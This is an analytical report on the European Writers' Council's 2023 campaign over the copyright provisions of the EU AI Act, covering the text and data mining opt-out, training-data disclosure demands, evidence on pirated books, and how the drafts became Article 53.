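# The European Writers' Council and the copyright rules of the EU AI Act

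## The European Writers' Council and the EU rule on text and data mining

The European Writers' Council (EWC) is a Brussels-based federation of national associations of writers and literary translators. It represents only authors of books; publishers and journalists have their own federations. In 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the EWC lobbied for rules that would make AI companies disclose the works they train on, ask authors for consent and pay them. Much of that campaign was a response to an exception in EU copyright law that has, since 2021, allowed anyone to copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has objected in advance. The EWC argued that AI companies were using this exception to take books without paying.

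The European Writers' Council began in Berlin in 1977 as the European Writers' Congress. According to its *Who We Are*, it has been a non-profit association under Belgian law since 2006 and took its present name in 2009. By its own count, the federation had 46 organisations in 31 countries and over 160,000 authors in April 2023, 49 organisations and 220,000 authors by July 2023, and 55 associations in 34 countries and over 260,000 authors in 2026. The jump in mid-2023 presumably reflects changes in which associations belonged more than any change in the number of working writers.

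Four people have spoken most for the European Writers' Council on AI. Nina George, a German novelist, was president in 2023, with Miguel Ángel Serrano of Spain and Maïa Bensimon of France as vice presidents. George is now commissioner for political affairs and leads the federation's AI task force with Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general. Bensimon also works on the task force.

### Why training a model involves copying

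Copyright gives an author control over reproduction, which EU law defines very broadly. It covers temporary and permanent copies of all or part of a work, whether or not a person reads them. A company that trains a language model makes many such copies. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, fetches text and stores it. Engineers then strip out formatting, remove duplicates and convert the text to a uniform format before they feed it to the model. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) lists scraping, pre-training and training among the activities that often involve copies relevant to copyright.

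Some scholars had wanted a narrower right that would cover only uses of a work as a work and leave mining free. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a blog post on the 2019 reform, explains that EU lawmakers instead assumed that mining needed an express exception for legal certainty. The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on the point for language models, but one of its Advocates General, who advise the judges before they decide, has given his view. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered in November 2026, Szpunar (2026) concluded that training such a model does involve acts of reproduction. He warned that some of his views on training were provisional.

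### Who may copy, and on what terms

If training involves copying, a developer needs either a licence or an exception. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the copyright directive, contains two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Because it is a directive, each member state had to write the exceptions into its own law, and the national versions differ somewhat.

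Article 3 lets universities, research institutes, libraries, museums and archives copy works to mine them for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids such mining is unenforceable. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, for any purpose, so it is the article that matters to a company building a commercial product. The European Commission's first draft covered only research. Under Article 4, rightsholders can opt out by reserving the right to mine their works, and they can also forbid mining by contract. A miner may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. Lawyers disagree on whether building a generative model counts as mining.

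Both articles require lawful access. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give subscriptions and open-access publication as examples, and also include anything freely available online. This last category favours miners, because a sample chapter that a novelist posts on her own website is lawfully accessible to a crawler, even though she posted it for readers and never thought about mining.

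Neither article requires anyone to pay rightsholders. Under Recital 17, member states should not provide for compensation, on the ground that any harm to rightsholders would be minimal. This reasoning is odd because it assumes that the exception is limited to scientific research, which is true of Article 3 but not of Article 4. Yet the recital rules out compensation under the "exceptions", in the plural, and so under both articles. An author who wants money for commercial mining must therefore opt out first and then find a company willing to buy a licence.

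Article 7(2) of the 2019 directive subjects the mining exceptions in both articles to an older constraint, the three-step test. An exception to copyright may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightsholder. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Every breath you take is intertextual* (2025) traces the wording to Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, from which it passed into the TRIPS agreement on trade, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and a 2001 EU directive. Even where a company has met every condition in Article 4, authors can use the test to argue that such a wide reading of the exception reduces the ordinary market for their books. Szpunar considered each of the three steps and did not think they required a narrower reading of the mining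 exception.

### Opting out with one novel

Article 4(3) requires a reservation to be express and made "in an appropriate manner". Under recital 18, only machine-readable means are appropriate for content that is publicly available online, including metadata and a website's terms and conditions. In other cases, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

A novel may exist as a printed book, an e-book and an illegal copy on a piracy site. Before anyone writes a notice, someone has to work out who is entitled to do so. The directive gives the choice to the rightsholder. A novelist who has granted her publisher exclusive rights may also have given it that choice, depending on her contract and on national law. Many contracts are older than the rule.

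In a printed book, the obvious place for an opt-out is the imprint, the page near the front with the publisher's details and the copyright notice. A sentence there would be a unilateral declaration of the kind the recital allows, but it does nothing for copies already in circulation. In *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026), a submission to the European Parliament, the European Writers' Council accused Anthropic and Amazon of buying out-of-commerce European books in bulk, scanning them in the United States and destroying them, and added that an opt-out was "never possible". This seems too strong as a reading of the directive, since a declaration need not be inside the book, but it is about right as a description of the writer's position. Publishers don't reprint old books just to add a declaration, and the directive doesn't specify where a company scanning books would have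 to look for one made later.

The rule is harder to apply to e-books because it is unclear whether a paid download is "publicly available online". A careful publisher would therefore add a machine-readable notice.

 The directive does not define the phrase, and a file behind a payment page fits it badly.

The notice can go into the metadata of the e-book file or onto the website that hosts the text. The most common tool for websites is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. It works by web address and cannot name a particular book. TDMRep, a protocol from a community group of the web standards body W3C, was designed specifically to express reservations under Article 4(3). With either tool, the person who runs the server has to act. A novel's text may be on the publisher's site, a retailer's preview pages and a library platform,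 none of which the author runs. Quintais remarks that for online content the opt-out seems to target mainly website owners. Self-publishing does not solve this. According to the EWC's 2026 submission, Amazon offers its self-publishing authors no machine-readable opt-out. The EWC puts the number of new titles affected in the European markets at over 500,000.

Even a publisher who controls the server cannot be certain that a notice counts. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer's case against a German non-profit that compiles training datasets, the appeal court in Hamburg held that automated systems must be able to act on a reservation. According to the law firm Garrigues, this means software must be able to find, interpret and apply the notice reliably. Germany's Supreme Court is reviewing the judgment. Several protocols compete, and internet engineers have tried to agree on a shared vocabulary.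 Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that, as of December 2025, they had defined two terms, neither of them close to consensus. The European Commission has been trying to get agreement on a list of protocols. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) also reports on a study of a central registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprint. That would be a real change for books, since a fingerprint identifies the text wherever it appears.

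A pirated copy of the novel may carry no opt-out notice, because nobody with rights in the novel controls the piracy site and whoever uploaded the file may have cut out the imprint. The condition of lawful access ought to help, since a company that knowingly copies from an illegal source should fall outside Article 4 whether or not anyone has opted out. But the recital on freely available content does not specify who must have put it online. Quintais also lists as an open question whether an opt-out attaches to the work or to each digital copy. A notice in the official e-book would protect the pirated text only if the opt-out attaches to the work. In its *EWC Statement on Artificial “Intelligence” based on theft* (2023), the EWC asserted that training datasets contained copyrighted books taken from piracy sites, though the only source it gave was a Substack post.

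Even if the publisher and every retailer do all of this correctly, the author still cannot tell whether anyone respected the notice. A server log may show that a crawler visited the site, but only the site's operator sees the log, and a visit does not prove that the text was used to train a model. To check, the author would need to see the training data. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a blog post from May 2023, identified this as a clear shortcoming of Article 4. Its example of a working opt-out involved images. Artists could search the public dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the company that ran the search tool reported the removal of more than a billion artworks by late April 2023. That figure is also evidence against the EWC's claim, in the same month, that the opt-out was "not applied anywhere", but it depended on an unusually open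 dataset and is weak evidence about books.

A recent court case shows how hard it is to prove that a model was trained on particular works. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google partly on the ground that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible, in part because there was no evidence that Google had used those articles for it. A single novelist is unlikely to have better evidence. Because of this difficulty, the EWC tied the opt-out to disclosure. It wanted to replace the opt-out with a consent requirement and was prepared to accept the opt-out only for a transitional period. For as long as the opt-out lasted, writers needed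 to know what was in the training data.

### The AI Act's timetable and the trilogues

The AI Act gave the federation a chance to ask for that. The Commission had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, before generative AI was a public issue. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The institutions then negotiated and reached a deal on 8 December 2023, though *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) gives the date as 9 December. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The copyright duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, applied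 a year later.

The negotiations between June and December 2023 were trilogues, in which small teams from Parliament and the Council meet in private, with the Commission taking part, and bargain over a single compromise text. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. The public can read the opening positions and the final law but gets no full record of who proposed which words or what they conceded in return. Drafts from the middle of the process reach outsiders mostly through leaks. The 2023 Wolters Kluwer post called the trilogue stage the EU's political version of a "black box".

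The EWC's letters and statements are public, so readers can compare its requests with the Act. A match does not establish that the EWC's lobbying was the cause, because others were asking for similar things. Communia, a group that defended the opt-out as a fair balance between rightsholders and developers, also called for transparency about training data in the spring of 2023.

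## What the council asked for in 2023

Between February and November 2023 the EWC published or co-signed at least seven statements on the AI Act. The earliest was mostly about labels on machine-made works. By the summer the EWC had turned to training data and was making demands that several of its allies did not share.

### From labels to licences

Six federations of writers, composers, screen directors, screenwriters, actors and musicians objected to a change in the draft Act in the European Writers' Council's *Joint statement from authors' and performers' organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (9 February 2023). The Commission had proposed requiring anyone who used AI to generate or manipulate images, audio or video to disclose it. The Council of the EU wanted to exempt content in evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works. The federations saw no need for secrecy and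 feared that others would use the exemption against them. They also insisted that AI companies obtain consent before using authors' work, but they did not mention the mining exception or ask developers to list the works they had trained on.

In its statement of 24 April, the European Writers' Council asked the EU to rewrite the exception so that companies would pay for mining through collective management organisations, which collect licence fees for many authors and distribute them. Each writer would choose whether to opt in, and developers would have to obtain both collective and individual licences. The council also wanted the opt-out made enforceable for a transitional period. Developers, not authors, would have to prove which works the developers had used.

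A paid exception is hard to reconcile with an opt-in, because it lets a company copy a work without asking as long as it pays, while an opt-in lets the writer refuse. The EWC probably meant that writers would choose whether to join a collective scheme, which would make the two compatible, but it did not say so.

In April, the EWC asked for labels on machine-made press articles, books, translations and audiobooks. This went beyond the Commission's draft, which did not cover text. The EWC also wanted publishers to tell authors when a machine had translated their books. It opposed copyright protection for machine output and suggested a separate law inspired by the EU's 1996 directive on databases.

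### July and the ART principle

Parliament's position of 14 June gave the campaign a specific text to respond to. Its Article 28b(4) proposed requiring providers of generative foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

IFRRO, an international federation of organisations that license the copying of texts and images, thought this phrase too vague to enforce. In *EWC joins IFRRO statement on the AI Act proposal* (2023), which the European Writers' Council (EWC) posted on 18 July, IFRRO asked for a rule that would make clear which works a developer had used, where it had collected them and for what purpose. IFRRO also wanted developers to exclude illegal sources and respect opt-outs in all jurisdictions. It did not ask lawmakers to replace the opt-out with consent, so the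 EWC was supporting a more modest position than its own.

The federation's second statement, dated 24 July and posted two days later, was much more ambitious. Miguel Ángel Serrano, who had replaced Nina George as president since April, signed it. The European Writers' Council (2023) condensed its demands there into the ART principle (authorisation, remuneration and transparency).

The EWC based its demand for authorisation on the claim that the mining exceptions do not cover machine learning for generative AI, so developers need a licence. It asked the Commission to clarify the point and lawmakers to reform the exception. In the meantime, it wanted publishing contracts to deal with the opt-out and the book sector to agree on technical standards for it. If a work carried no notice allowing or forbidding its use, the EWC wanted the developer to have to make sure that the use was lawful. This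 would reverse the rule in Article 4, which lets developers treat the absence of a notice as permission.

Reform was unlikely. The law firm Freshfields quoted the Commission as "not planning to revise this directive", although the Commission promised to keep following the effects of AI on the cultural sector. A group of companies and researchers also opposed another copyright reform. In the European Alliance for Research Excellence's *Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter of 12 July, they praised the mining exception as future-proof and asked for legal clarity instead.

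On transparency, the EWC complained that Article 28b(4) concerned "data" when it should concern copyrighted works. The complaint was only partly fair, since Parliament's wording already referred to training data protected by copyright. But a developer can summarise its use of protected data without naming a single book, and the EWC wanted authors to be able to trace their works. It also wanted proof of legitimate use, which no summary would provide. The EWC considered this transparency necessary for remuneration, because it did not think anyone could set up a licensing scheme for untraceable works.

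The July statement also contained the federation's harshest demand, the immediate shutdown of existing systems "if based on theft". The EWC repeated it in September as a call for a "clean slate". The EWC did not explain who would decide which systems had to close, or what would happen to products other companies had built on them. None of the joint statements it signed from September onwards includes this demand.

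Parliament's draft now also had its own exception to the labelling requirement, for cases where freedom of expression or of the arts and sciences made it necessary. The EWC objected that these freedoms belong to humans and that the exception would extend them to machines. A more natural reading is that the exception protected the person using the software, such as a film director with a synthetic crowd scene. The EWC also argued that there could be no effective opt-out or licensing without labels. This is hard to follow, because a label on a machine-made novel doesn't show which books the developer copied to train the model. The EWC's argument from April is better, that readers have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote the book they are reading.

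The federation wanted no exception to labelling, even where machine output made up only a small part of a human author's work. Its partners were more flexible, and the joint statements of September and November allowed labelling rules to vary with the type of content, so as not to hinder the content's exploitation, and rejected only broad exceptions. The EWC kept campaigning for labelling after the Act became law, for instance in *A Call for Transparency Regarding AI Generated Books* (2025).

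### Two joint statements with one title

A coalition of European and international creators' organisations had also attacked the mining exception in a joint statement, whose file is dated 17 July. Edward Hasbrouck of the US National Writers Union sent long extracts to a W3C mailing list. Hasbrouck (2023) reports in *Authors', Performers' And Other Creative Workers' Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence* that the coalition held that current mining failed the three-step test and so violated the copyright directive itself. The coalition also said creators could not use the opt-out in practice, because they could not see what AI companies were using and could hardly find a procedure for objecting.

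On 26 September thirteen federations, including the EWC, published a statement under the same title as the July text, but the two differ on the law. The European Federation of Journalists' version, *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023), omits the July passage on the three-step test and the call to clarify the scope of the exceptions. The federations complained that neither Article 4 nor the EU's data protection law was "adequately enforced" against AI developers, and that neither could work without strict transparency. They wanted disclosure to cover personal data as well as protected works, which makes sense for a coalition that included actors and voice artists.

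This position was milder, because by complaining that the rule lacked enforcement, the federations accepted, at least for the moment, that it applied. They did add that legislation must reflect the change from mining for research and trend analysis to mining for generating content. They gave no reason for softening their position, but they may have judged that negotiators working on the AI Act could improve transparency but not change the copyright directive.

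In October the EWC joined the European federations of publishers and booksellers in a statement for the Frankfurt Book Fair, asking the member states and the Commission to improve on Parliament's transparency rule. Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) dates the statement to 19 October, but the EWC's own page gives 18 October. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Creamer's *'The potential to undermine democracy'* reported that the statement appeared on the Wednesday the fair opened, which was 18 October. The three federations complained that developers had used millions of books without permission, but they did not ask for an opt-in or a shutdown. The publishers' federation was meanwhile planning an event at the fair on how authors, publishers and booksellers could protect their works under the existing mining rules.

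### Why the Act should not name Article 4

On 23 November, two weeks before the final deal, the same thirteen federations made their last appeal. In the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023), they asked for strong record-keeping, disclosure of the use of protected content, and proof that training had complied with EU and national law. They also opposed attempts to replace binding duties on foundation models with self-regulation.

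They then asked that the Act not mention specific mechanisms "such as the one in art. 4 of directive 2019/790", meaning the opt-out. They argued that the Act should "withstand the test of time" and that the opt-out had yet to prove its legitimacy and effectiveness in this field.

The federations probably had another reason for their position, though they did not put it this way. If the Act required AI developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, developers could argue that lawmakers regarded training as a form of mining. Authors who had not opted out would then find it harder to claim that a company needed their consent. The EWC had denied in July that the exception covered generative AI at all, and a reference to Article 4 in the Act would have weakened that claim.

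The request fits awkwardly with the rest of the campaign. In April the EWC had demanded a workable opt-out for a transitional period, and in July it had joined IFRRO in asking lawmakers to ensure that developers respected opt-outs. Even in November the federations argued that the protections in the copyright directive could not work unless the AI Act imposed transparency. These positions are compatible. Publishers and standards bodies could make the opt-out work without the AI Act, and disclosure would help authors whether the law required their consent or only let them opt out. But a negotiator who received both the July and the November texts might reasonably have been unsure whether authors wanted the opt-out strengthened or left out.

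### The evidence on pirated books

The European Writers' Council (EWC) based its charge of theft largely on books from piracy sites. It made its fullest case in *The success of Generative AI in the book sector is based on theft*, posted on 28 September 2023. Nina George and the translator André Hansen had written it in German for Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 16 authors' associations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

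George and Hansen named four pirate collections, Library Genesis, Z-Library, Sci-Hub and Bibliotik, as sources for language models including GPT, BERT, StableLM and Meta's models. They wrote that "Book3 and The Pile" contained 190,000 copyrighted titles and that volunteers were investigating another 1.2 million. Besides the Substack post that the EWC had cited in April, they could now cite reporting in *The Atlantic* and *The Washington Post*, and a lawsuit by 17 American authors, including George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult.

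The count of 190,000 titles is the best-supported part of the analysis. Books3, as the collection is properly called, was one of 22 components of The Pile, a training dataset that its makers had released and documented. Outsiders could therefore search it for particular authors. The further 1.2 million titles were only a line of inquiry. To link a dataset to a particular model, someone also has to establish that the developer used it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built its dataset, so "proved" was too strong a word for that model. The general claim that some developers had trained on pirated books had better support, including research that Creamer reported.

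### Two versions of the Stanford study

To show that AI companies were hiding their sources, the EWC relied on a study from Stanford University. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten developers the day after Parliament's vote. They extracted 22 requirements from Parliament's text and kept the 12 that they could check from public information. Each developer received between 0 and 4 points on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored everything independently and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. (On this measure 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance.)

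In July the EWC told lawmakers that, according to this study, none of the 12 largest providers, "including Open AI, Microsoft, or Meta", would comply with any of the requirements in Article 28b(4). The study covered ten providers, and the EWC may have confused the number of providers with the number of requirements, which was 12. Greenberg's *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* also does not include Microsoft in its list of models.

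The scores do not support the claim about compliance either. The non-profit EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points across five requirements on data and computing resources. One of these was the summary of copyrighted data, worth 4 points, so EleutherAI must have scored at least 3 on it. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, scored 36 points overall, according to Techzine's *Foundation models largely non-compliant with AI Act*. Greenberg reports that its only zero was for failing to state in which EU countries the model was on the market.

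Under the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance*, a developer earned 2 or 3 points for some grounded discussion of specific copyrighted materials, and 4 for a fine-grained separation of copyrighted from other data. This still fell well short of what the EWC wanted, because a developer could get full marks without giving writers a way to find their books in the data.

In the September analysis, George and Hansen gave a different account. They wrote that Stanford had "surveyed" twelve companies on 22 requirements, and that few of them disclosed the copyright status of their training data. The statement about copyright is now correct, but the number of companies is still wrong. The researchers had also assessed only 12 of the 22 requirements, and they had graded public documents without surveying anyone. George and Hansen also wrote that no company could report on safety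 audits or on strategies for reducing systemic risks. Bommasani and colleagues had found that relatively few developers disclosed such measures, and that none explained why its remaining risks could not be reduced.

The EWC did not need to exaggerate. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers did worse on disclosing copyrighted data than on anything else in the study, and concluded that companies could feasibly meet the 12 requirements. They warned that their work was not a genuine legal interpretation of the draft. Even with that caveat, an accurate summary would have helped the EWC and been harder for an opponent to dismiss.

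### Can a developer list every work?

The main objection to the EWC's demand for disclosure was practical. Quintais doubted that a provider could identify every protected work in its training data. Copyright in Europe doesn't require registration, so there is no complete register to check. It can also protect ordinary blog posts and holiday photographs. A company that has copied billions of web pages would have to decide which of them contain protected works, whether the protection has expired and who owns the rights, and the pages often don't include this information.

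Communia, which had supported transparency about training data in the spring, and Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free licences, raised another objection in Creative Commons' *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), written for the trilogue meeting of 24 October. They asked for a balanced and tailored approach to foundation models, with transparency that served more purposes than copyright, and they wanted to keep the mining exceptions. On this view, the public has an interest in knowing what goes into a model even where no rightsholder has a claim, but what developers must disclose should be proportionate to what they can reasonably do.

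The European Writers' Council and the publishers' and booksellers' federations replied in a joint statement in October 2023, *For the sake of the book chain and democracy*. They argued that disclosure was "technologically simple" and would draw on data that developers already collect and organise. Disclosure was meant to let rightsholders assess whether a developer had used their work.

This answers part of the objection. A developer that downloads a collection of books has file names, and one that crawls the web can record the addresses it visits. Either could publish these records without deciding who owns the rights to each text. Authors could then search the records for their own titles, which they can recognise much more easily than developers can. Books3 had already made this kind of search possible. Web addresses would be less useful, because an address may not show which texts were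 on the page when the crawler visited.

The reply does not justify the stronger demand of July, that developers identify the copyrighted works and prove that each use was legitimate. To meet it, a developer would have to work out the legal status of every item, which Quintais thought unrealistic. The EWC moved between the two demands without distinguishing them. A searchable list of sources would have been easier to defend, and would probably have been enough for most writers to find out whether a company had copied their books.

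### Many voices asking for similar things

The EWC was one of several groups lobbying on the Act, so its statements show what it wanted and where it differed from its allies, but not what it achieved. In April 2023 a group of German authors and performers sent a letter, seen by Reuters, asking for tougher rules on providers of foundation models, according to Fox Business' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns*. IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023), published by the recording industry's federation on 19 July, sets out the demands of a coalition that included authors, news publishers, film producers and photo agencies. The Stanford researchers also lobbied for transparency. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes extensive contact with EU legislators in the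 months after the June study.

On 18 July the EWC also privately sent comments and proposed amendments to the members of Parliament in charge of the Act. Comparing those amendments with the successive drafts would give much better evidence of influence than any of the public statements.

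## How the drafts became Article 53, and how the council judged it

None of the drafts made public in 2023 required developers to ask authors for consent, but they differed over what developers would have to disclose and prove. Parliament's clause of June 2023, Article 28b(4)(c), required only disclosure and did not mention the mining exception. The summary it called for had to cover "the use of copyrighted training data", according to Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, a blog post on the December deal.

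The Spanish Council presidency went further in a compromise draft that autumn. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, an earlier post on the same blog, providers would have to publish a summary of their training content, with information on their internal copyright policy. Before offering a model in the EU, they would also have to demonstrate that they had taken adequate measures to train it in compliance with EU copyright law, particularly Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. The reference to Article 4(3) brought the opt-out into the negotiations.

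The final Article 53(1) covers the same two subjects. Point (c) requires a provider to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and comply with opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technologies. A version leaked two days before the deal used the softer verb "respect" instead of "comply with" and required state-of-the-art technologies only "where applicable". Point (d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers.

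For writers, the final text was mostly a step back from the compromise draft. Unlike the draft, it does not require a provider to show in advance that it trained its model lawfully. The provider only needs a policy, which point (c) does not oblige it to publish. In November the EWC and its partners had asked for proof of lawful training and no mention of Article 4, but the negotiators dropped the proof requirement and kept the reference to Article 4.

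### From "copyrighted training data" to "content"

The change from "copyrighted training data" to "content used for training" broadened the summary, which must now cover everything the provider trained on, including public-domain books and licensed material. It also spared providers from having to sort protected works from the rest, which had been the main practical objection to Parliament's clause. Wolters Kluwer called such sorting unworkable and the new wording a clear improvement.

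But Parliament's clause would at least have required providers to address copyright material specifically. A provider can now describe its training content without stating that any of it is protected by copyright. The EWC had complained in July that the clause should concern works, not data, and the word "content" does not resolve that complaint.

Under Recital 107, the summary should cover the whole range of sources without much technical detail. A provider can name its largest datasets, describe the others in prose, and protect its trade secrets. The recital also states that the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. That purpose is missing from the passage as it leaked on 6 December, so rightsholders did gain something late in the process.

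A list of the main collections would reveal the use of a pirate library such as Books3 if the developer named it, but a novelist could not learn from it whether a crawl of billions of web pages had picked up an illegal copy of her book. Wolters Kluwer nevertheless expected high-level descriptions to be enough for outsiders to judge whether a developer had used lawfully accessible sources. That seems right for a known pirate library but doubtful for a crawl of the open web.

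Both copyright duties also apply to developers who release their models under free licences, although the Act exempts many of them from its technical documentation requirements. Recital 106 extends the policy duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad. Wolters Kluwer thought this necessary but was unsure whether it was legally feasible, because a recital in a law that is not a copyright law seemed to widen the reach of the EU's text and data mining rules.

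### The push for self-regulation

In November 2023 these clauses nearly disappeared along with the other rules on foundation models. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no sanctions for breaking a code. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and worried that stricter rules would hurt innovation in Europe. Two young AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules.

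The dispute was about innovation and safety, but the copyright clauses were part of the same package, and Wolters Kluwer warned that they were at risk. This is why the authors focused so heavily on self-regulation in their last appeal, on 23 November, though the subject has little direct connection to books. After 38 hours of talks in December, the negotiators settled on binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way for providers to show that they comply.

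The table compares the main demands that the EWC made or co-signed in 2023 with the Act.

| Demand | What the Act contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on model developers | Article 53, with a voluntary code as an aid to compliance | Met |
| Disclosure of training content | A public summary, without a list of works | Partly met |
| Respect for opt-outs in all jurisdictions | A policy duty, whose reach abroad depends on a recital | Partly met |
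| Labels on machine-made works | Machine-readable marking of output, but no general duty to put a visible label on novels | Partly met |
| Proof that training was lawful | No such duty | Refused |
| No mention of the Article 4 opt-out | Article 53(1)(c) names it | Refused |
| Consent and payment | Nothing beyond existing copyright law | Refused |
| Shutdown of systems "based on theft" | No such duty | Refused |

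### How much of this was the EWC's doing?

The EWC can claim little credit for the disclosure duty. Parliament's committees approved the clause on 11 May 2023, less than three weeks after the EWC's first statement on the mining exception and well before its July campaign. The clause was already in Parliament's text when the trilogues started. Record companies, film producers, news publishers and the Stanford researchers also wanted disclosure, and some of them had far more money for lobbying than the EWC. The EWC won none of the demands that went beyond those of its allies, such as the shutdown.

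The reference to Article 4 went against the council's request. It was probably only a small burden on the developers. A Wolters Kluwer post found that when the US Copyright Office collected comments on AI in the autumn of 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stability AI and Hugging Face all accepted a need to respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily, while arguing that American law let them train without permission. Google presented its own tool, Google-Extended, as compliant with Article 4. According to the post, this was almost certainly wrong, because the tool covers only Google's models, while the directive lets a rightsholder reserve the right to mine a work against everyone.

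The EWC can plausibly claim, at most, a share in defending the clause in November, when it was at risk. But the authors' organisations credited Parliament with that defence, thanking it the following spring for championing the new rules during the negotiations.

### "A first step" and "a temporary fix"

Broad coalitions of creators and rightsholders called for approval of the Act on 1 February 2024 and welcomed Parliament's vote on 13 March. The EWC was more guarded. On 25 April, it and twelve other organisations published the *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* (2024). The signatories, who included literary translators, journalists, composers and actors, called the Act "a first step in the right direction" and welcomed the duties to comply with copyright law and to publish information about training data. But they wrote that even a well-implemented Act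 would be only "a temporary fix" unless lawmakers also secured transparency, informed consent and payment.

Most of the statement is about the mining exception. The organisations had failed to keep Article 4 out of the Act, so they now had to argue that its presence changed nothing. They wrote that the Act refers to the exception but "does not effectively extend the scope" of it. This is formally correct, since Article 53 does not amend the copyright directive.

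They pointed out that copyright exceptions must be interpreted narrowly under EU law and that the Court of Justice had not decided whether this one covers generative AI. The directive does not mention AI, and they thought its drafters did not have large generative models in mind. The rule of narrow interpretation does apply, but the Court has also held that an exception must remain effective and serve its purpose. The directive's definition of mining is also broad enough to include methods that nobody foresaw in 2019.

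Finally, the organisations invoked the three-step test. They argued that generative models systematically use protected works to produce synthetic content that closely resembles those works and competes with them, and that an exception permitting this would be hard to reconcile with normal exploitation or with authors' legitimate interests. Their further claim that such a wide exception would serve no public policy objective goes too far, because the directive's recitals name private-sector innovation as a reason for Article 4. Their point about competition is stronger, but it depends on connecting the copying during training, which the exception permits, with the harm they describe, which comes from what people later do with the model. Much of the legal dispute is about whether that later harm counts.

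The European Writers' Council and its co-signatories also argued in the statement that if the opt-out worked, it should already have led to licences between AI companies and the original rightsholders, and creators should have received information about the resulting revenue. Neither had happened. This is good evidence that writers were not benefiting from the opt-out, though it does not show that the exception excludes AI training. The organisations also wanted creators to have a say in any opt-out even after transferring their rights to a publisher, because the contracts and treaties behind such transfers did not foresee AI. They asked for creators to be compensated both for the use of their work in training and for the output it helped to generate.

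### Scholars and lawmakers on both sides

Later in 2024, the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober gave the authors' position a more technical basis in a study for Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations. They argued that mining extracts information from works, such as how often a word occurs, while generative training also takes in their expression, including the choice and order of words. They concluded that training is not mining and that Article 4 does not apply to it. They also argued that a trained model can contain copies of works it has memorised. Dornis and Lucchi (2025), in *Generative KI und der Anwendungsbereich des EU-Urheberrechts*, applied a similar critique to the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice and concluded that generative uses fail the three-step test.

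The directive does not distinguish between information and expression, though the distinction is attractive. Its definition of mining includes the search for patterns and correlations, and a language model learns how words follow one another by finding patterns in expression. Anyone who wants to exclude training has to read a limit into the definition or rely on the three-step test.

In February 2025 the authors got support from Axel Voss, the German MEP who had steered the copyright directive through the European Parliament. He told *The Guardian* that the directive had not been meant for generative AI, and he called the resulting gap in the law irresponsible. Voss is well placed to say what lawmakers had in mind in 2019, but a court would give one politician's recollection six years later little weight against the text of the directive.

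The opposite reading begins with recital 105 of the AI Act, which says that developers may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse training content, but need authorisation to mine a work if the rightsholder has opted out. This implies that they need no authorisation if nobody has opted out. According to Wolters Kluwer, the reference to Article 4(3) should have ended the debate, because the lawmakers who adopted the AI Act clearly recognised that the exception applied to generative models, even if the lawmakers of 2019 had not considered such models.

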